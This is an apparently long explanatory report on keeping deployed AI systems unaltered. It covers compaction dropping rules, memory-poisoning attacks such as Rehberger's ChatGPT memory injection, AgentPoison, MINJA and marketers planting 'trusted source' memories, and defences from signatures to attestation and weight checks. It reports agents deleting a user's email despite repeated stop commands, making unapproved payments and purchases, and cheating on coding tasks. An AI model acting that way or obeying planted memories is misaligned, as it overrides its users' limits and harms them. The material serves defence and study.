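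A fault in token selection, unlike a changed instruction, doesn't give the model a description of how to behave. It can turn "is" into "isn't" in one answer and put a Thai word into the next, but these errors don't favour any particular outcome. An attacker who controlled the same code could favour one, for instance by blocking every token that would begin an approval of a refund. A code fault can also redirect a model by changing its instructions. The July update to Grok did this when it happened to restore a set of instructions that the bot then followed.

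The May version of Grok was both redirected and less competent, since it kept returning to one subject and failed to answer the question. People noticed within hours, whereas Claude's scattered errors went on for weeks. But redirection can also be hard to catch. The February instruction affected only certain answers and was discovered because a user saw the prompt. If the airline's assistant received a hidden instruction to mention refunds only when a customer asked twice, it would stay polite, fluent and on topic, and few travellers would have reason to complain.

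## How can corrupted memory change what an agent pursues?

People wrote the instructions that caused trouble in the Grok and Amazon Q incidents. An agent also writes some of its own instructions, by saving text that it reads back later. If that text loses a rule or gains a false one, the agent can behave differently even though its weights, code and system prompt are still as the developer approved them.

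### How an agent remembers

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window, and a long job can fill it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) explains that most agent software deals with this by compaction, usually when the window is 90–95% full. The software asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. The agent can reopen any files it has saved, but an instruction that appeared only in the conversation is lost unless the summary repeats it.

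Notes that persist between sessions follow a different cycle, which *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) divides into retrieving, working and writing. When a request arrives, the software finds relevant notes and adds them to the request. A common method represents the request and each note as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and picks the few notes that match the request most closely. After the task, the memory system saves information about it, such as a full record, a few extracted facts or a set of linked notes. Agents often search document collections the same way, so a false paragraph in a company manual can reach the model much as a false note does.

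All of this reaches the model as text, alongside the user's request. The model cannot reliably distinguish a preference saved by the user from one that came from the agent's own guess or a stranger's email, so it may act on any of them.

Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. It may also save a record of having forwarded them, which repeats the instruction, so deleting the saved preference would not be enough to stop the leak.

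### The inbox that lost its instruction

An agent can also lose an instruction without any attacker. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an agent had started deleting her email. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini in her home. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote in the post that Willison reproduces. Her screenshots show that she told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept running commands. She ran to the computer and shut the agent down there.

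Reports differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, puts it at the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

The cause is also less certain than the headlines suggested. Yue herself attributed the incident to compaction. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after receiving three new ones.

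Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect by running a similar task 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the approval rule in 75 sessions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the rule survived. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had already recast the job as deleting emails.

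### "Never pay without approval"

Suppose the airline has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. A manager gives it the job and one rule in the same message. After the agent has processed 31 of 40 invoices, its context fills up and the software compacts it.

| | Full conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Settle this month's supplier invoices | Settle this month's supplier invoices |
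| Rule | Never pay without approval | (missing) |
| Progress | 31 of 40 checked, approved and paid | 31 of 40 paid |
| Next step | Check invoice 32 and ask for approval | Check invoice 32 and pay it |

The agent compares invoice 32 with the order, finds that they match and sends €4,800 to the caterer. The payment looks competent because the right company received the right amount. The agent is still pursuing its assigned task, but without the manager's limit. If it then saves a note that the airline pays matching invoices directly, next month's session may retrieve the note and treat it as established practice, turning one missing line into lasting drift.

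In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule against purchases above $100. Agents from seven model families always obeyed the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, which replaced earlier context with a summary, they broke it in 43% of runs. Across nine such tasks, the violation rate rose from 0% to 30%. In a subset of runs, a separate model judged whether the rule had survived in the summary. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it hadn't.

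Whether the agent misbehaves depends mostly on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as the spending limit, because training cannot teach a model that a particular airline wants a manager to approve its catering bills. They rose by only 6 points for rules that express ordinary safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because models tend to refuse such requests anyway.

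### How much do summaries drop?

Estimates of how often summaries preserve instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted a rule at the start of conversations about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries kept only 17% of these rules on average. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints, and found that the next summary kept 81% of them.

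Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies were set up. The first study used mostly fairly small summarising models and placed a single, isolated rule far from the end of the conversation. When Wang and colleagues shortened the conversations to 10,000 tokens, some summaries kept about 90% of the rules. Chen's results also depend on the length of the summaries, which were deliberately short. Violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300.

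The real sessions did better on average, but their losses followed a worrying pattern. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can finish an invoice run without knowing that it should have asked first. It can also work out much of what it is building by rereading its files, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation that was summarised.

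Some stronger models also lose rules when they summarise their context. Salle and colleagues gave three of them a programming task with three rules against cheating, and the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The average loss grew from about one rule at the first compaction to nearly two by the tenth, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule. Part of that rise may reflect which models compacted most often. The agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect losing the rules has.

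### Planting a false memory

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Chen found that text hidden in a document could cause the summarising step to leave out a legitimate rule. The first version of the text failed completely against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the best of several versions tried led the model to break rules in 65% of runs. Most research, however, concerns attackers who add something to memory.

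Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, that an attacker could corrupt it. His Embrace The Red blog post, *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, describes how he planted false memories through a shared document, an image and, less reliably, a web page. ChatGPT added saved memories to the end of its system prompt, so they were included in every new conversation. OpenAI closed his report in May, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw.

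In June he reported a more harmful version, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send everything the user typed to an outside server, in that chat and all later ones. In September, OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out. Websites and documents could still write memories after the fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was one of two early experiments that measured how well such attacks worked on agents that learn from past cases. It tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. The attacker had to be able to write to the agent's memory or to a document collection it used, and the user's request had to contain a trigger phrase. The attacker chose a phrase that gave these requests a numerical signature unlike that of any normal request,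 so the search reliably returned the planted records. With fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned, the agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time. The complete attack succeeded 63% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80%. Performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needed no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker was an ordinary user of an agent that kept one shared memory for all users. Carefully worded requests led the agent itself to write misleading records, such as one that treated a patient's data as stored under another patient's name. When someone later asked about the first patient, the agent could return the second patient's prescription. Of the attacker's requests, 98.2% produced the intended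 record, and 76.8% of later requests about the chosen subject went wrong.

These rates came from memories with few other records. On one hospital dataset, MINJA's success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, because the false records competed with more harmless ones. On another hospital dataset and a shopping task, the success rate stayed above 80%.

### From spyware to marketing

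By early 2026 the technique had spread to ordinary businesses. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) reports that its researchers examined links in email over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant favourable memories. The prompts came from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. Typically, clicking a button that offered to summarise a page opened the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request, which also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

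Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. But companies did try to change what other people's assistants recommend, which is better evidence of an active threat than any of the laboratory attacks on weights. An assistant with a planted memory still answers the user's question, but some of its advice promotes the company that planted it.

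Newer models still have this problem. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant invented facts about a user, which could stay in memory unused until a later conversation. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. However, an assistant that saves a false fact will not necessarily act on it.

Yang and colleagues followed the later steps by chaining ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks into sequences of up to 35 sessions. The attacker's only intervention was to add one malicious passage to something the agent read in the first session. The table gives the share of later tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attacker's aim. Another model had improved the "refined" passages through repeated trials. In the last column, the agent started with about 50 harmless conversations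 in memory and worked on a mixture of task types.

| Memory system | Basic passage | Refined passage | With a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora (facts linked to full records) | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Almost every system saved the passage, so the systems differed mainly in what happened afterwards. Graphiti stored it but usually returned related facts that left it out. Letta keeps some text permanently in the agent's view. In long sequences without the earlier history, its agent still followed the passage in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When the history was included, the passage apparently didn't reach the permanently visible text.

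A long-used assistant may therefore be harder to poison than one with an empty memory. But the low rates in the last column accumulate over a sequence. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of sequences.

Testing an agent only when it reads something malicious would miss much of this. With Graphiti and a refined passage, the agent obeyed in the first session in 4% of runs, but in at least one later session in 30%. It had more opportunities to obey later, but all of them depended on memory. The instruction also spread. Averaged over the five systems, about half the retrievals of refined passages included copies or rewritten versions added to memory after the first session. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

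### Protecting rules and notes

The lowest-overhead remedy for lost rules is to keep them out of the summary. Chen's software stored each rule separately and restored it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full conversation.

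However, someone must first identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that read only the user's messages and added any rule it found to a list. This preserved 90–95% of the rules. In tests that offered two possible actions, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. Reading 100,000 tokens of conversation took at most 13 seconds. Operators can also put a rule in the system prompt, which many frameworks don't compact, but users usually can't.

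Agents can still break protected rules when a message falsely claims to come from the operator. When Chen added a recent message of this kind, presented as an update, agents broke the rules in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as the operator's own and stating that nothing in the conversation could override them only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine updates need a separate channel that text in the conversation can't imitate.

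Recording where each note came from should help with planted memories too, for instance by letting the software treat a claim from an email as information and never as an instruction. But the agent has to keep that record each time it rewrites the note. Even an accurate record can mislead. The marketing links that Microsoft found put the advertiser's words into the user's own message box, so a log would correctly list the user as the source. A signature on the stored note wouldn't expose the problem either, because the agent did write it. Labels also can't restore a rule that a summary has dropped. When Chen marked incoming material as untrusted data, agents whose summaries had lost a rule broke it about as often as before.

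Screening notes before the agent saves them has had mixed results. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious requests. A prompt written for MINJA's attack on hospital records caught 131 of 135 malicious requests there but none in the shopping or question-answering tests. A general prompt caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such checks are much weaker against attacks less direct than a plainly corrupt note, such as several notes that do harm only in combination. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving notes freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

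Some simple measures stop particular attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier attack through web pages needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would defeat it. Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. Expiry dates limit how long a false note can do harm, but Dong and colleagues observe that an attacker can plant the note just before the victim arrives. Expiry can also delete useful rules, since one such as "never pay without approval" may be among an agent's oldest notes.

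Microsoft and Rehberger both advise users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Rehberger also wants the software to ask before it saves or deletes memories based on outside material. A note that names a company as a trusted source would be fairly easy to spot. But neither Microsoft nor Rehberger gives figures for how often users find planted notes, and Yue's experience isn't encouraging. She works on AI alignment, and after searching her agent's files for one particular kind of instruction, she still couldn't be sure she had found them all.

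## How can an operator check that nothing has been altered?

An operator who still has an approved copy of a system can compare the running version with it, which is much easier than judging whether the answers have changed. The operator needs more than one comparison, because checking the weights file misses changes after loading, and checking memory doesn't show whether the right file was loaded. There is no agreed standard for how much checking to do. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping model weights secret, but that nobody has published an equivalent for keeping them unaltered.

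### Hashes and signatures

The operator can first check the model when downloading it. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and the common method SHA-256 produces one that is 256 bits long. Flipping one bit in a weights file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The airline's engineers can hash their copy and compare the result with the hash the developer published. This detects disk corruption, broken downloads and deliberate edits, including an edit to only seven neurons.

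The comparison fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash, so developers use digital signatures. A developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't forge one.

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which defines how text splits into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that covers all these files with one signature. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. To verify the model, the operator's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares each hash with the one in the manifest.

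*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns against signing a model's files separately. If someone combined this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, both signatures would still be valid. Listing a hash for each file also saves time, because a computer can calculate the hashes in parallel and a user can check only the files they need.

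A valid signature is useful only if it comes from the right signer. The people who uploaded PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI" could have signed it under that name, and the signature would have been valid. CoSAI advises operators to check first that the signer is on a list of those they trust. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that several Hugging Face accounts offer Meta's Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. Security researchers run some of the others to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who uploaded a model.

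Developers also have to protect their private keys. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to a login account instead of a long-lived key and records the signature in a public log. This moves the risk to the account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that the system does not handle a compromised account, and recommends two-factor authentication. The real owner can at least check the log for signatures they didn't make.

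CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it, since somebody could change the file in between. In practice, these checks often depend on the operator. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF describes an arrangement in which the model hub Kaggle creates and checks signatures when people upload models. But in July 2026 Maruseac still described automatic checks by PyTorch and similar libraries as something for the future.

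### Alterations before signing

A signature covers whatever bytes are in the file when the developer signs it. If an insider changes a weight from 0.015625 to −0.015625 before then, the altered model will pass every later signature check, and the original will fail.

CoSAI says that a signature guarantees only that a model has not changed between signing and verification, and that an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and publication. Google adds that signing lets users trust a model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training resumed from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model, but a signature on that model would still have been valid. A signature would also be valid on a model that had learned a backdoor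 from poisoned data.

Developers can narrow this gap by signing earlier. CoSAI recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication, so that any change in between causes a mismatch. It also describes signed statements about a model's origin or properties, such as its score on a test. A signed test result is especially useful against drift because it ties the file's hash to the copy the developer evaluated. None of this proves that the model is harmless, but users can tell who signed a statement if it turns out to be false.

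Converted models need such statements too. Many operators run a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, so the developer's hash no longer matches. Whoever converts the model can sign the new files along with a statement that they came from the original. The current OMS format allows only one statement per file, and Maruseac says a model with a long history could have tens of these files. His group is working on a format that combines them. An early proposal put each statement on its own line, which would have let somebody remove a statement by deleting its line.

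### Prompts and other stored data

A single fixed hash works better for weights, which rarely change, than for system prompts and company documents, which people edit often. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the NSA and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies issued in May 2025, recommends digitally signing the original version of a dataset and having the person responsible for each revision sign that revision. It also recommends hashes and checksums for data in storage or in transit, and signature methods that should withstand quantum computers.

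One proposal is that organisations keep the history in an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone rewrite old ones. If the stored data fails its check at the start of a training run, the organisation would abort the run and audit the whole database.

The guidance is mostly about training data, but the same method would work for the airline's refund policy. If the 24-hour refund window became 24 minutes, the ledger would show who changed it and what it was before. But it wouldn't show whether the change was a good idea. For example, the xAI employee who told Grok to ignore certain sources could have signed that edit like any other.

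OpenSSF also plans to use its signing tool for the instruction files that agents read. Maruseac expects this to be easy, since the tool already treats a model as a collection of files.

### Attestation, from start-up to the decryption key

A correct weights file offers little protection if the server's operating system alters the weights on their way to the GPU. Secure boot partly addresses this by having each stage of start-up run the next only if an approved party has signed it. Measured boot records what each stage loads so another computer can check it later.

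The record sits in special registers that no program can set directly. Before a component runs, the stage that loads it hashes it and updates a register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{hash}\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{hash}(\text{component})\big)$$

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. An altered driver can't remove its own entry, because an earlier stage made that entry before the driver ran.

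Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to make access to a model depend on this record. The design uses an enclave, a protected part of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. Its main purpose is to keep weights and user data secret, but it also prevents unapproved software from getting hold of the weights. It works like this:

1. Engineers build the software that will load and run the model inside the enclave, and record its hashes.
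2. The model's owner encrypts the weights. A separate key service holds the decryption key, with a rule that only an enclave with the approved hashes may have it.
3. The server starts, and its hardware measures the boot process, the operating system and the enclave's software.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware produces an attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key, and signs it.
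5. The enclave sends the document to the key service over an encrypted connection.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its rule. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave, which alone has the private key, recovers the decryption key and unlocks the weights.

If an intruder has changed the operating system or the loading software, the measurements no longer match, so the key service does not release the key and the model doesn't start. Customers who rent access to a model and have no weights file to hash could also benefit, because their own software can check the attestation document before it sends any data.

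The GPU has to be inside the protected area too. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave features. An operator can instead attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is not fully secure because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

Attestation shows that the expected software started, but not that the software is sound. If attackers have compromised the computer that builds the software, the malicious version has the approved hashes. The paper's best remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code and confirm that they get identical results. Bugs in the approved software also remain, and an attacker who exploits one after start-up doesn't change the earlier measurements.

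The key service's rule can be a weak point as well:

- An attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account may be able to edit the rule and grant themselves access.
- If the rule still accepts a retired version of the software, an attacker can start that version and exploit its known flaws.
- If the rule accepts an enclave in debug mode, an attacker can watch what happens inside it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that works with many models. Its measurements would be the same whichever model it loaded, so they can't confirm the weights. To confirm those as well, an operator should have the enclave verify the weights' signature before running them.

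Someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment costing under $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running programs without any protection. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope, so an operator still has to trust whoever can open the server.

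### A second person for every change

Software passes attestation if the operator has approved it, so somebody has to examine changes before approval. The usual method is two-person review, in which one employee proposes a change to the code or the prompt and another must read and accept it before it goes live. If xAI had enforced this for Grok's prompt in May 2025, the person who edited it would have needed a colleague's agreement.

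Exempting some changes from review makes it less effective. SLSA, a framework for securing software production, gives the example of a company that exempts documentation. An attacker submits a malicious program named "help.md", which looks like documentation, and later persuades a user or an automated process to run it, all without breaking the company's policy. A system prompt is also plain text, so an exemption for text files could let someone add a new instruction without review.

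Administrators are another common exception, since they can often switch the controls off. SLSA recommends that the same rules apply to everyone and that changes to the rules also be reviewed.

Even a careful reviewer can approve a change without foreseeing its effects. The July 2025 update that brought back Grok's old instructions changed code, and someone who read only the changed lines might not have realised what text the bot would receive. It would help to build the complete prompt before and after each update and show the reviewer every difference. This would help much less with a fault like the one in Claude's compiler, which never changed the prompt and appeared only under certain conditions.

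### Scanning the weights in memory

Once the model is running, error-correcting code (ECC) memory is the first defence against memory errors, though it can miscorrect three bit flips that are close together. It also does not protect against a malicious program with permission to write to memory, because the hardware calculates valid check bits for whatever the program writes.

An operator can also have the software check the weights at intervals after loading the model. The software first calculates a checksum for each part of the weights and stores it elsewhere, then recalculates the checksums at each interval and compares them with the stored ones. The hashes from the signed manifest usually won't work here because the software may have converted the weights or split them between GPUs while loading them.

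Reading the weights costs surprisingly little. A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 54 GB. If the GPU can read 1,000 GB per second, one scan takes

$$\frac{54}{1{,}000} = 0.054 \text{ seconds}$$

and one scan a minute uses

$$\frac{0.054}{60} = 0.0009$$

or about 0.09% of the available memory bandwidth. A standard model reads all its weights to generate each token anyway, so the scan adds about as much memory traffic as one extra pass through the model every minute.

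This estimate covers only the reading. The GPU also has to calculate the checksum, and a cryptographic hash takes more work than a simple sum. A simple checksum is enough to detect accidental flips, but an attacker who can write to memory could choose changes that leave the checksum the same. An attacker with full control of the machine could also replace the stored checksums or turn the scan off.

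Errors can do damage until the next scan finds them. With one scan a minute, a bit flip at a random moment goes unnoticed for 30 seconds on average. In that time, a copy of the model that handles 20 requests per second would answer about 600 of them with a damaged weight. Scanning twice as often would halve that number but double the computation spent on scanning. An attacker could also change the weights just after one scan and restore them before the next.

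### LM-Fix: testing the model with a known input

The other approach is to run the model and check that it still calculates the same numbers. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) feeds a fixed piece of text through a healthy model and saves the output of its last layer, then repeats the test later and checks whether the two outputs match exactly. Most random bit flips don't change which token a model picks, but they often change some of the numbers behind that choice, which the exact comparison detects.

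In each of ten models, the researchers flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time. The table gives the share of flips detected by tests of different lengths, with the extra running time in brackets.

| Model and number format | 1 token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integers | 34.8% (0.5%) | 99.8% (1.4%) | 99.9% (4.5%) |
| QwQ, 8-bit floating point | 9.6% (0.3%) | 95.7% (2.8%) | 97.5% (9.2%) |
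| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% (0.5%) | 93.6% (4.0%) | 98.1% (17.0%) |
| Llama 2 13B, float16 | 24.3% (0.4%) | 91.1% (1.0%) | 97.7% (3.5%) |

Across all ten models, the 200-token test detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of flips, averaging 94.7%, and added between 1.0% and 7.7% to the running time. The added time is for running the test after every request, with answers up to 200 tokens long. Running it every few minutes would add much less time, but a flip could go undetected until the next test, as it can between checksum scans.

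The flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the lowest bits. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these "silent safe" flips because they hardly changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The word "safe" is a little too strong, because perplexity is an average and a flip in the lowest bits can still change individual answers, as the KV cache experiments showed. A checksum of the weights would detect these flips too.

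LM-Fix has one clear advantage over a checksum because it tests the processor as well as the memory. A GPU that multiplies incorrectly can fail the test even when every stored weight is correct, though it can also pass, because some defective chips make errors only very rarely.

The method also detected every attack in a test of two published techniques that flip 5 to 25 chosen bits, but the test used only one small model. This result is much weaker evidence that the method would detect careful edits to a file. An ordinary test passage might not reveal the Lazarus backdoor, whose neurons stay inactive without the trigger. In a mixture-of-experts model, damage to an expert that the test text doesn't activate would also go undetected.

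Exact comparison will raise false alarms unless the test runs under the same conditions each time, because a different batch can change the numbers slightly. Tahmasivand and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

LM-Fix can also repair the damage it finds. It first compares each layer's output with a saved reference to find the faulty layer, then narrows the fault down to particular rows and columns of weights. It then solves a set of equations for the original values, treating the bits of each weight as a whole number to avoid rounding errors. This can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is over 100 times faster than reloading the model, but it requires storing extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size.

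### A checksum for shared cache blocks

Neither a scan of the weights nor LM-Fix would detect a flipped bit in the saved results for the airline's system prompt. Yamamoto and Matsuura wrote about 100 lines of code for vLLM to cover this case. When a block of the cache is complete, the software copies it to the computer's main processor, hashes it and stores the hash. It hashes the block again each time before a new request reuses it. If the hashes differ, it discards the block and recalculates it from the prompt.

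In tests, the code detected all 120 injected flips. It raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without faults and had no measurable effect on speed. A flip can still go undetected if it occurs after the check but before the GPU reads the block, or before the software has stored the first hash. The check would also miss an error if a faulty processor calculated the block wrongly before it was hashed, because the hash would match the wrong numbers.

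The speed result probably doesn't apply to busy servers. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent one request at a time on a workstation whose processor and GPU share the same memory. On most servers, the software would have to copy the blocks from a separate GPU. Each block of 16 tokens takes up about 2.25 MiB in the model they used, so a 1,600-token system prompt fills 100 blocks, or 225 MiB. At 100 requests per second, the software would have to copy almost 24 GB every second, which could use up most of the bandwidth between a GPU and its host. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest calculating the hashes on the GPU, which would avoid the copying.

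Yamamoto and Matsuura offered their code to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. In a later paper, Yamamoto and Matsuura raised their severity score for the flaw from 1.8 to 5.3 out of 10, partly because a flip in the top exponent bit can make the service useless to everyone who shares the prompt. Flips that leave the answers fluent would score 2.5.

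### Which checks cover which threats?

The table's entries apply if the operator records the reference values for checksums and LM-Fix just after loading the model, and if the checksums cover both the weights and the shared cache. "Partly" means the check can detect or prevent some cases.

| Threat | Signature | Attestation | Second reviewer | ECC | Repeated checksums | LM-Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
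| Weights file edited after signing | Yes | | | | | |
| Model altered before signing | | | | | | |
| Server's operating system or drivers altered before start-up | | Yes | | | | |
| One employee's unauthorised edit to a prompt or code | | | Partly | | | |
| Approved update with an unnoticed fault | | | Partly | | | |
| One bit flipped in the loaded weights | | | | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Three flipped bits that ECC repairs wrongly | | | | | Yes | Partly |
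| Intruder rewrites the loaded weights | | Partly | | | Partly | Partly |
| One bit flipped in a shared cache block | | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Processor that computes wrong results | | | | | | Partly |
| False note or lost rule in agent memory | | | | | | |
| Same weights, different behaviour on other hardware | | | | | | |

Most cells are empty because the check doesn't cover the part that changed. LM-Fix runs its own test text and never reads the cached system prompt. Other cells are empty because the reference already includes the alteration. Checksums and LM-Fix can't detect an edited weights file if the operator recorded their reference values after loading it. For the same reason, no check in the table can detect a change made before the model was signed. Only a trusted earlier copy or a test of the model's behaviour could reveal it.

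Agent memory has no approved version to compare with, since the agent is supposed to keep changing it. A ledger could show when a false note was added and help the operator remove it, but it couldn't show that the note was false. Rules the agent shouldn't change, such as "never pay without approval", are easier to protect because the operator can store them separately and hash them like any other fixed file.

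The last row is empty because nothing has been altered. CertiK's model, for example, behaved differently on a Mac and an Nvidia GPU without any alteration. Comparing the two machines' calculations would reveal little, because harmless rounding differences are common. The operator could use attestation to restrict the model to the type of machine it was tested on, but the value of that restriction depends on the quality of the tests.

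## Can monitoring behaviour reveal an alteration, and what should follow?

A company that rents a model over the internet can't hash its weights or scan its memory, so it can only check the answers. An operator with its own servers also needs to check them, because a faulty processor or a bug in token selection can corrupt answers even when every stored bit is correct. Unaltered systems often give different answers to the same request, so saving an answer and checking whether a later one matches it is not a reliable test for alteration.

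### Why the same request gives different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate, since the software normally picks each token at random from the likely ones. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but not all the variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different outputs.

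The remaining variation comes from rounding. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't remove them. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests are in the batch, and the operator can't keep all of these constant on a busy service.

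A monitor therefore has to ask whether today's answers differ from the reference by more than an unaltered system's answers differ from each other.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical test. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the live system and to a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the weights or the same service at an earlier date. In the main experiments there were 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then calculates

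$$D = \text{average within reference} + \text{average within live} - 2 \times \text{average between the two}$$

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the live system, but an answer from the reference matches one from the live system at only 9. D is the sum of the two within-group averages minus twice the between-group average, so here it is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero. To judge how large D could be by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time.

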